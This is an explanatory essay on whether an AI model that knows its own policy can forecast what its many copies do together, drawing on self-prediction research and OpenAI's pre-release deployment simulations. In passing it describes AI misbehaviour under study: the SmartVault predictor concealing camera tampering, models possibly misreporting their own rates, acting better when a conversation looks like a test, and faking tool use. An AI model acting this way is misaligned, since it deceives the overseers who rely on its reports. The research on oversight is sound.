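# Whether an AI model that knows its own policy can predict what its copies do together

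## What is being asked, and the simple argument for yes

Companies that offer large language models to the public run many copies of one model at the same time. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in an April 2024 statement that Willison (2024) reposted on his blog that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which never changes afterwards. Each copy carries on its own conversation, usually with no access to the others, but some effects on the world come from all the copies together. The question is whether a model that knows how it would act could infer from that what all its copies do in total.

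A pollster has to interview many people to learn what a country thinks, because people differ. Copies of a model are the same, so it seems that interviewing one should be enough to predict the others, but whether it is enough depends on more than their sameness.

### The terms, and a bank in trouble

Suppose a rumour spreads that a regional bank is failing, and its customers ask an AI assistant whether their savings are safe. Each copy of the assistant either advises its customer to move the money to another bank or does not. The advice is harmless and perhaps prudent for a single customer. But if a hundred thousand customers follow it in the same week, the bank may collapse, harming people who never asked an assistant anything.

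A *copy*, or instance, is one running session of the model. All copies have the same weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to any input, but each has its own *context*. The context is everything the copy has in front of it when it acts: instructions, conversation, documents and tool results. Much of it comes from the business that deploys the assistant. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the current weather. That copy refuses to answer a passenger's question about rain, while a copy with the same weights but without the instruction answers it.

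The *policy* is the rule, fixed by the weights, that gives the probability of each action in each context. The rule is probabilistic because a language model computes a distribution over possible next words, and software then draws from it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this is why ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question. In practice the answers can vary even at "temperature 0", the setting at which the software should always choose the most likely next word. Two copies can therefore share a policy, face the same context and still act differently, so someone who knows the policy perfectly knows only how likely each action is.

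*Aggregate behaviour* is any quantity defined over all the copies. In the bank case, it could be the number of customers who receive the advice, their share of everyone who asks, how unevenly the advice is spread across the days of the week, or whether nearly all the copies end up giving it. The bank's collapse is a further outcome, because it also depends on the bank's reserves and on how many customers follow the advice.

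One more term connects the policy to the total. The *context distribution* is how often each kind of context occurs across all the copies in use. Write π(a | c) for the probability that the policy assigns to action a in context c, μ(c) for the share of copies that face context c, and N for the number of copies. The expected number of copies that take action a is then

N × Σ μ(c) π(a | c),

where the sum runs over all contexts. Suppose a million customers ask, one per copy. Eight in ten have savings below the limit of the deposit insurance, and to them the policy gives the advice with probability 0.02. One in ten has savings above the limit, and there the probability is 0.6. The remaining tenth paste in a news article about the rumour, with a probability of 0.3. The expected total is 16,000 + 60,000 + 30,000, or 106,000 customers.

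### The camera and the reporter

It is harder to say whether a model "knows" a total like this one than whether the total exists. Discussions of such questions usually start from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems do what people intend. The report describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that uses sensors and actuators to guard a diamond. A trained model called the predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries them out. People judge which predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search picks the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

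Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would still show a diamond on its pedestal. The people judging the footage would then approve that sequence.

Christiano and colleagues argue that in such a case the predictor does "know" about the tampering, because it uses information about the tampering to make its forecast. It correctly forecast what the camera would show after the camera had stopped showing the room, and it could not have done so without that information. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model holds internally and uses, whether or not it reports it.

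To get the information out, the three researchers consider adding a *reporter*, a second output component (or "head") that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person who saw the footage would believe. The two give different answers when a plan fools the people watching, which is when the answer matters, and the training data contain no such case. How far anyone can overcome this difficulty is a large subject of its own.

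Harm from many copies resembles the tampered camera in one respect: a person looking in the ordinary place sees nothing wrong. A reviewer who reads any one of the 106,000 conversations finds a defensible reply. A mild real instance comes from Schipper (2026), in *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, who gave ten naming briefs to 19 models and found that they kept proposing the same few names. On GitHub, where programmers store their code, projects called Ledgerly went from 10 to 803. Nothing is the matter with any single suggestion of "Ledgerly", and the crowding appears only in the count. (The count is Schipper's own. It covers names that people may have thought of unaided, and the 19 models are not copies of one.)

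Developers are usually best placed to notice such patterns. Askell and colleagues give this as a reason for Claude to follow Anthropic's more specific guidelines, because the company sees patterns across many interactions that single conversations may not reveal. But a developer sees them in records of what has already happened, so it matters a good deal for oversight whether one model holds information about the joint harm of many copies. If it does, overseers could ask for that information before release and, where asking failed, try to draw it out with something like a reporter. If it doesn't, even a perfect reporter could not extract it, and overseers must run many copies and measure the total harm.

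### The argument in steps

The case for yes is short.

1. All copies run on the same weights, so they share one policy.
2. The model knows that policy.
3. So the model knows what each copy does in each context.
4. The aggregate behaviour is made up of those acts.
5. So the model can infer the aggregate behaviour.

In the right conditions, predicting the group from one copy's policy works very well. *The Same Dice*, Artificial Wasteland's preregistered experiment of November 2026, asked each of forty fresh copies of one Claude model for a number from 1 to 100. All forty answered 37, so anyone who knew what one copy would answer also knew what the whole group would answer.

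Anthropic's January 2026 constitution does not say that the choices of different copies are correlated because they share weights, a statement that would support the first premise. The nearest passage says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions write to Claude. The constitution suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, and choose the reply that is best across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the answer.

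That reasoning is about the variety of senders, but the exercise makes sense only if the thousand identical messages get much the same treatment, which is the first premise. A later passage comes closer to stating this premise. It says that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". The constitution therefore supports the premise as an assumption behind its advice. Clinton's account of one unchanging file on every server is more direct evidence, at least for the Claude models of 2024. The thousand-user exercise is also a small aggregate forecast, for which the model has to make up the context distribution.

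### Where it could fail

The second premise could be false. The weights produce the model's behaviour, but the model may still be unable to describe that behaviour, just as a fluent speaker may be unable to state the grammar of the language. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to try to predict its own behaviour accurately on request, but they also allow that its introspective reports may not match what goes on inside it. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts its own behaviour by comparing what it says it would do with what it then does.

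Even if we grant the second premise in full, there is still a gap between the third step and the conclusion. A model that knows what a copy does *in each context* knows a long list of conditionals. For example, a copy might give the advice with probability 0.6 if the customer has large savings and 0.02 if the customer has small savings. The list doesn't include which contexts occur, or how often. This is hard to learn from a single conversation, because a copy advising one saver can't see the other 999,999, and Claude, as Askell and colleagues note, can lack persistent memory and often knows little of the wider situation around its task.

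The relevant part of a context can also be something nobody thought to mention. In another round of the number experiment, forty copies were told to choose a number that few of the others would choose, and eighteen chose 60. Most of the copies had looked for a source of randomness, found a session identifier in their surroundings and calculated a number from it, but the identifier was the same for all of them. When the copies were told that the identifier was shared, their answers clustered again, at 58 and 86. Copies that each had a private token spread out about as well as they would have by choosing at random. A forecaster who knew the policy but not the identifier would not have predicted the cluster at 60. This was one model on a toy task, so the result doesn't show how common such effects are.

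A copy that knows its own policy still doesn't know how many copies there are, and it can't learn this from a single conversation. If the copies advise about one saver in ten to leave the bank, they send away 106 customers if a thousand ask and 106,000 if a million do. Only the larger figure is likely to trouble the bank.

The formula above treats the context distribution as given in advance, but when copies interact, the contexts depend partly on the acts the model is trying to add up. Customers post the assistant's replies online, other copies find the posts in searches, and the pasted-in article may itself describe what the assistant has been telling people. Copies can also address one another directly. Askell and colleagues describe deployments in which one Claude instance sends instructions to others working under it.

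A forecast can have the same effect. Suppose a copy predicts 106,000 pieces of advice, and the alarmed developer puts that figure into every copy's instructions, which changes every context. The forecast will be too high if the copies grow more cautious, or too low if they take the figure as a sign that the bank is doomed.

### Three senses of "can predict"

Some of the disagreement about the argument is likely to be about the word "can", which covers at least three claims.

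The weakest claim is that the aggregate is *derivable in principle*, meaning that the policy, together with the facts about the copies' contexts, number and interactions, determines the total, or at least the probability of each possible total. Arithmetic determines the googolth digit of pi in the same way, even if no one ever calculates it. The model's self-knowledge makes no difference to this claim, because the weights determine the policy even if the model doesn't know the policy, and an engineer with the weights and enough information about the contexts could do the derivation just as well.

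A stronger claim is that the aggregate is *computable in practice*, meaning that a copy with realistic time, tools and information could reach a useful estimate. The sum takes a minute with three kinds of customer, but real contexts come in far more kinds, and the copy would need a source for most of their probabilities. The estimate need not be exact, however. An overseer who wants to know whether the bank is in danger can tolerate an error of a few thousand customers, but hardly a tenfold one.

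The claim that matters for a reporter is that the model already represents the aggregate in its internal states, as the predictor represents the tampering. The SmartVault argument does not show this by itself. The predictor had to keep track of the tampering because the footage depended on it, but a good reply to one saver does not obviously depend on how many other savers get the same reply. Anyone who holds that the model represents the aggregate therefore has to name something in its output that would be different if it didn't.

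Computing an estimate is different from already holding one, and a model can do either without the other. A copy might work out the 106,000 when someone asks, even if no part of the network held that figure or anything equivalent to it beforehand. A later model whose training text included Schipper's count could hold the information that AI models crowd onto the name Ledgerly without having derived any of it from its own policy.

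## How well models know how they would act

A model can have a policy without knowing it, just as a fluent speaker may be unable to state the rules of grammar. For example, a copy may send 60% of large savers to another bank without representing that figure anywhere in its network.

Researchers test for this knowledge through *self-prediction*. They ask a model what it would do in a described situation, then compare its answer with what it does in a separate session. The question can be about a single reply ("Would your answer to this prompt be an even number?") or a rate over many situations ("How often would you give up a correct answer when the user objects?"). A forecast for a million copies needs rates, because the expected total is a weighted sum of them. The experiment that started the current debate asked mostly about single replies.

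### Predicting a single reply

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, studied pairs of models that behave differently, such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. They recorded one model's answers to many prompts and wrote questions about a property of each answer, such as its second character, whether it was an even number, or whether it favoured the more wealth-seeking of two options. Asking for the answer itself would have let the model ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply answer the prompt. They then trained the model on 30,000 of these questions about itself, and trained the other model on the same questions about the first. Neither model could reason in writing before it answered, and the test used six datasets left out of training.

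Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. If the training examples were the only source of information, GPT-4o should have done at least as well as Llama. Its accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% even as the researchers added more examples. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, scoring 49.4% to Llama's 36.6%. The researchers concluded that each model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

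In a further test, GPT-4o was trained on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, which changed its behaviour. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had shifted, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that GPT-4o was not relying on a memorised description of its old behaviour, which would have produced the opposite pattern.

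Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself by working out what it would say within a single pass through the network, then identifying the property it was asked about. That would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about the length of their reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character's name in a story, since such replies run to many words and one pass does not produce them. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they themselves would give way to the user. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. The training also brought no clear gain on a test of how well a model coordinates with itself. Advice to a worried saver is long and given under pressure from the user, so it is more like the tasks where the method failed than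 those where it worked.

Llama's advantage in predicting Llama could also arise without inner access. Two models trained on different data will differ in many ways, and a model may best predict whatever most resembles it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models without any extra training. For each pair of sentences, they measured directly how probable each model found the two, then asked the model which was better English. Some of the models were near twins, built alike but started from different random weights. If models had privileged access, a model's answers should track its own probabilities better than its twin's, but they did not. Agreement rose with the similarity between two models, and was no higher than that similarity would predict when a model was compared with itself. Even within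 one model, the correlation between answers and probabilities on grammar never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, had the same result.

The two results do not flatly contradict each other. Song and colleagues studied untrained models on grammar and word choice, and they acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) interprets the dispute to mean that models do model themselves better than other models because they have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but that this does not demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing.

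The rival explanation, that a model predicts best what most resembles it, is less of a problem for forecasts about copies than it seems, because a model should then predict its copies best of all. The larger problem is low accuracy, which was below 50% after training for that task and, for GPT-4o, 32.6% before it.

In his own experiments, Lindsey inserted a pattern of activity representing a concept, such as text in capitals, into a model's computation and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. This is evidence that the model has some access to its internal activity during the current session. Knowing how often it gives a certain kind of advice across a million sessions is a different ability and needs a separate test.

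### Predicting a rate

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran that test in *Strangers to Themselves*. They used nine evaluations, covering topics including demographic bias, factual ability, lying under pressure, cheating on a task's scoring, and breaking company rules while acting as an agent. They tested twelve models from six laboratories, counting Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, once with written reasoning and once without. Each evaluation is divided into conditions, and each condition has a rate. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is a school or university subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user objects.

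The model predicts its rate for every condition, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour, and 0 means they don't show which conditions are worse. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject, and a constant prediction like this scores 0.

The averages over all models and evaluations were as follows.

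| Information given | Who is asked, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
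| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The other models, each about itself (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Measured behaviour of the other models | Nobody | +0.53 |

Plain self-report is close to worthless here, and giving models more information helps. The score of +0.24 when models saw the exact items could still reflect some self-knowledge, which the rows beneath it test. One question showed models the same items but asked about AI agents in general. If the models were drawing on self-knowledge, this change should have lowered the score, but the two scores differ by no more than chance would produce. The average of other models' statements about themselves did better still, although averaging many answers reduces noise and so gives it an advantage over a single answer. A fairer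 comparison scores each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers scored +0.27 against the model's own behaviour and +0.25 against the behaviour of others.

A model learned less from its own record than an outside analyst did, in a test that used Claude Sonnet 4 as the analyst.

A low correlation could also result from measuring the behaviour too roughly, so Blandfort and Pawar estimated the best score a perfect forecaster could reach given the sampling noise, and dropped the cases where even that score was low. When the models saw the exact items, their typical prediction reached 27% of that best score. Their answers were also consistent, with two halves of the repeated answers correlating at 0.8 to 0.95. Misunderstanding the question cannot explain the result on the five single-turn evaluations, since the model saw the same items it would face. On the longer agent tasks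 it saw only the opening, so the difficulty of foreseeing a long interaction remains a possible cause.

A model might also know its rate and withhold it. To test this, the researchers borrowed a survey method in which the respondent says how many statements on a list are true but not which ones, so no single admission is visible. The method also recovered nothing in the cases where direct questions had failed. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

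The negative result would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing particular to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of the reliable variation belongs to the individual model, as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. The share is about 0.04 for factual ability, where models find the same subjects hard, and reaches about 0.97 on tests of following company rules as an agent. One case is especially telling. In an evaluation of decisions about people of different ages, sexes and races, models differ a good deal from one another and each model saw every item in full. The question about itself and the question about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

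After the researchers removed everything that the average of the other models could predict, a model's item-by-item self-prediction still added a correlation of +0.12. Most of this correlation came from that same evaluation and from sycophancy. The correlation could reflect self-knowledge, or a good reading of the items that the other models' average missed.

On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models gave a lower rate for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 0.15 when they had only a description and 0.09 when they saw the items. In the bank example, suppose the question makes the advice sound harmful and the model reports 0.45 for large savers instead of the true 0.6. The forecast would then be too low by 15,000 customers. Averaging the answers of more copies would not remove the error, because they would all err in the same direction. This example does not cover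 how the error grows once copies react to one another.

The problem persisted in larger models. On the four evaluations where a comparison was possible, the frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement can't be ruled out.

### Can training supply the missing knowledge?

If a model does not know how often it acts in a given way, developers could measure the rates and train the model to report them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four open models, and each got better at predicting how readily it answers Yes to various kinds of question. But the training also changed the behaviour, because the same weights produce both the behaviour and the self-description. The measured tendency to answer Yes shifted by 0.05 in Gemma-4-31B and by 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's new self-description partly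 described the model as it was before the training.

After training, Gemma's self-reports on the demographic evaluation improved by 0.41. A forecast based only on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.12, because training had made Gemma behave more like those models, so that part of the gain was not self-knowledge. The remaining 0.29 looks like learned self-knowledge, but it did not carry over consistently to other evaluations.

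The finding most relevant to copies comes from a repeat of Binder's training, which raised Llama's accuracy in predicting properties of its next reply from 45.8% to 73.6%. The score for its self-reports about rates barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern, so a model can become good at predicting its answer to a given prompt while learning almost nothing about how it tends to behave.

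Blandfort and Pawar propose a reason, which they label as interpretation. They suggest that the computation that produces the next reply already contains the reply's properties, so training only has to connect a property to an answer. A rate across situations is a property of the whole policy and does not appear in any single pass through the network, so training can only add it as a memorised fact. They did not look inside the models to check. If they are right, an aggregate forecast needs the kind of quantity that a model is least likely to have available.

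Models can also mispredict how they would respond to a single prompt and small changes to it. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) showed GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a simple arithmetic problem and a version with a misleading statement added. Both models said the statement would not change their answer, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 put the probability that its code would use certain built-in functions at 0.92, but only one of five samples used them. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the rate, but the gap is large, and this probability is the π(a | c) in the formula for the total. Training improved such predictions in three model families. In most comparisons, however, the trained model predicted itself no better than a different model that had learned to predict it, though one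 pair of models was an exception.

A model's policy can also depend on details that no forecaster would think to ask about. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated pipeline that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to locate the cause. Gemma-3-27B misread what a short function does in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30. Training models on thousands of such experiments made them better at predicting the effect of new edits, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each learned to predict the other as well as itself.

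Questionnaires predict a model's behavior no better than direct questions about rates do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) asked 25 models about habits particular to AI assistants, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers, and had people rate the models' writing. The average correlation between the models' answers and the ratings was 0.09. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40.

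### Results that point the other way

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report privileged access in models that had no special training. In their benchmark, a model must, for example, name the fourth word of its next reply or identify which of several paraphrased questions led to a given answer. On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. GPT-5.2 could also predict, without reasoning in writing, how it would decide ethical dilemmas after reasoning, and these predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were.

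That last result is impressive because the decision comes at the end of a long chain of text, and Binder's models failed at that kind of distance. But the comparison with other models does not include near twins, so similarity could still explain the result. Another task in the benchmark is close to the situation of copies. A model writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh instance of the same model has to guess it. Nearly every model scored above 90%, so it is hard to tell whether self-knowledge helped or the clues were simply good.

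Some models can also describe their general tendencies. Lindsey reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer risky lotteries, and that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Song and colleagues suspect that ordinary training text already links risky behaviour with descriptions of this kind. That explanation is less plausible for an extension by Plunkett and colleagues, which Lindsey also describes. They trained GPT-4o to choose between options using randomly generated weights on the options' features, and the model could report the weights without seeing its own choices.

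So a model can have a usable summary of its own tendencies, at least when it was recently trained to have a narrow one. The habits that matter for a bank run arise from the whole of a model's training, and self-reports were least accurate about habits like these, which nobody deliberately trained in. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged access "mixed", which is fair for single replies, but the evidence leans clearly against a model having privileged access to how often it does something across situations.

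An aggregate forecast does not need privileged access. A model that predicts its copies from general knowledge of AI assistants may still be useful, since such knowledge has some predictive value (+0.28 in Blandfort and Pawar's table). But another model with the same knowledge could also make the forecast, and measurements of other models' behaviour would predict the copies nearly twice as well.

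### Running a fresh copy

A model with the right tools can test how it would act by giving the situation to a new session of itself and reading the response, so it doesn't have to rely on its own description of how it behaves.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can predict how they would decide without knowing a person's race and sex. They gave GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without those details. Including the details shifted GPT-4.1's log-odds of "yes" against "no" by 3.85 on average. When the researchers told it to answer as it would have without knowing them, the gap from its actual answer without the details grew to 9.24. For Qwen, the gap grew from 1.34 to 5.46. Adding a rewritten version of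 the case without the details did not help while the original stayed in the conversation. Both models are weaker than the best models of 2026, which may simulate themselves better.

The researchers then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy and returns its answer. When told to ignore the person's race and sex, or to answer as if they did not know them, the models used the tool in 8% to 35% of cases. GPT-4.1's calls never stated the person's race or sex outright, but between a fifth and a third revealed the sex through a pronoun. Some calls left out the question, which the fresh copy needed because it could not see the earlier conversation. When the researchers supplied correct calls and the copy's reply, the final answers were closer to those the models gave without knowing race or sex than they were under any instruction alone.

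The models did not always accept the copy's verdict. In 79% of disputes between the user and somebody else, GPT-4.1 followed the verdict of a copy that did not know which party was the user. It did so more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it did not (76%). An overseer who wants the forecast should therefore read the fresh copies' replies, not the model's account of them.

For a situation that somebody can write down, this method replaces a doubtful self-report with a measurement. Take the three kinds of bank customer again and run n fresh sessions for each kind. If N_k is the number of customers of kind k and p_k the probability that one of them gets the advice, the standard error of the estimated total is

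√( Σ N_k² p_k (1 − p_k) / n ).

With 1,000 sessions for each kind, this comes to about 4,100 customers on an expected total of 106,000. That is close enough to tell whether the bank is in danger, if the sessions faithfully represent each kind of customer and the forecaster knows how many there are of each.

Rare acts are harder to catch. If a copy does something disastrous on average once in 100,000 sessions, there is a 99% chance that it won't happen in a thousand trial sessions, but a million copies running one session each will do it about ten times.

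*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. Running a copy is not self-knowledge by this standard, because an outsider with access to the model can start the same sessions using the same amount of computation. This also lets a developer measure what the copies do without trusting the model.

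A more serious limit is that the method depends on the prompt. A fresh copy answers the situation the caller writes, which may differ from the ones customers bring. To measure the effect of this difference, Blandfort and Pawar had a language model invent scenarios from a description of each evaluation, ran the models on them, and used the results to predict behaviour on the real items. The correlation was +0.14, lower than the +0.24 from asking the model about the real items. Basing the invented scenarios on the real items did not help (+0.11). The invented scenarios did much better (+0.56) on one evaluation, in which agents are tempted to act against their employer.

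## The situations the copies meet

Suppose a model did know its policy perfectly, down to the last probability, and suppose its copies had no effect on one another. It would still lack half of what a forecast needs. Dividing the expected total by the number of copies gives the *rate* of an act, the share of conversations in which it occurs:

r(a) = Σ μ(c) π(a | c).

The policy supplies π but not μ, the share of copies in each context.

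Suppose a model tells users they don't need to see a professional with probability 0.02 in medical conversations and 0.0001 in all others. If 1% of its conversations are medical, this happens about 299 times per million conversations. If 10% are medical, it happens about 2,090 times. The policy is the same in both cases, so the model can't work out which figure is right from its policy alone.

Knowing the policy does narrow the answer. The rate must lie between the act's lowest and highest probabilities in any context, which here are 100 and 20,000 per million. If the act is about equally likely everywhere, the range is narrow and the context distribution hardly matters. The range is too wide to be much use for an act that happens mostly in one kind of conversation. The forty copies that all answered 37 were an easy case because they faced the same question.

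### Replaying real conversations

A developer has a record of what users have been asking, which the model lacks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses such records to forecast a new model's misbehaviour. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts, lying about the use of tools or helping with violence. After the release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

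This method takes the formula's μ from the old model's traffic and gets π by running the new model. Like running a fresh copy, it uses no self-knowledge, so its success isn't evidence that a model could have made the forecast by examining itself.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes, and made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in hindsight. Across the 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

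The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a forecaster who knew only which kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others would also get a high correlation on a logarithmic scale. With GPT-5.4, for example, invented facts turned up about 320 times per 100,000 replies and extremist content about 5 times. A harder test compares the forecast with the assumption that each rate will stay where it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the forecast beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

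The simulation was more useful where behaviour had changed. For GPT-5.4, it was a better predictor than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 more stable ones. Across all the releases, it correctly predicted whether rates that changed this much would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covers only some of the categories. In those, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%, though there were only 13 cases.

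The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, also too low but much closer.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations. Because these requests were real, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came from that environment. The researchers suspect the main fault was in the software that ran the model, which differed from the version used for real customers. They have since corrected it.

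If the environment had been perfectly faithful, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in users' requests from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 therefore had a fairly small effect on the accuracy of the predictions. Requests probably change less between neighbouring releases than they do in the medical example.

Older conversations from a different source were also somewhat useful for forecasting. The researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who used ChatGPT models free of charge in 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic. So a forecaster with a rough idea of the context distribution can often predict to within a factor of three, at least for these kinds of misbehaviour.

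Rates also changed while a single model was in service, and for the typical category they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods, so users' requests may not explain all of the variation. But those instructions are part of every copy's context, so changing them also changes the context distribution.

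### What counts as the same situation

A copy that works as a coding agent responds to more than the opening of a conversation. It also reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results, and a realistic forecast has to reproduce all of that without letting an unreleased model act on live systems. In a further experiment with 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. Another model then tried to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulating model could see the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

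OpenAI has since used the method. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Whether a conversation looks like a test can also matter. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones. If a model behaves better when a conversation looks like a test, a conventional evaluation may measure π accurately, but in contexts that customers rarely produce.

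The simulation has a similar gap. The main study left out business customers, programmers who build on the model, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. It therefore wouldn't cover the worried savers who use a bank's customer-service assistant.

### What a model could know about its users

A model might not need the developer's records if training had already taught it what users ask, and there is some evidence that training does this. Chat models see each conversation as a single text in which special markers show who is speaking. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 only the marker that comes before a user's message, and the model wrote a plausible request. They repeated this with two Llama 3 models to produce four million requests. More than half of those from the larger model were for information, followed by creative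 writing, advice, planning and mathematics. The researchers found this mix similar to what people really ask.

They also report that the method works with models whose training never rewarded them for predicting the user's side of the conversation. They guess from this that models retain an implicit memory of the distribution of requests. If so, the weights store part of μ, which a forecaster needs.

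The memory may be of the training data rather than the traffic, though. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied the same trick to OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, and searched those data for the closest match to each text it produced. Many were near copies of training examples. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same numbers and correct answer as the original, and only the wrong options differed. Such requests show what the developers chose to train on, and developers often choose examples to improve a particular skill. Mathematics problems, for example, can make up a much larger share of the training set than of the traffic.

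Models differ widely in what they write when the prompt leaves the subject open. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models openings such as "Actually," without any chat markers. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Religion came up in 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and in less than 0.05% of those from GPT-OSS. Qwen models often wrote exam questions, which Kwon and Zou attribute to the exam data they were probably trained on. These results show that the subjects a model writes about most readily are a poor guide to what its users ask, though not that the models would misjudge their traffic, since the texts were not meant to imitate users.

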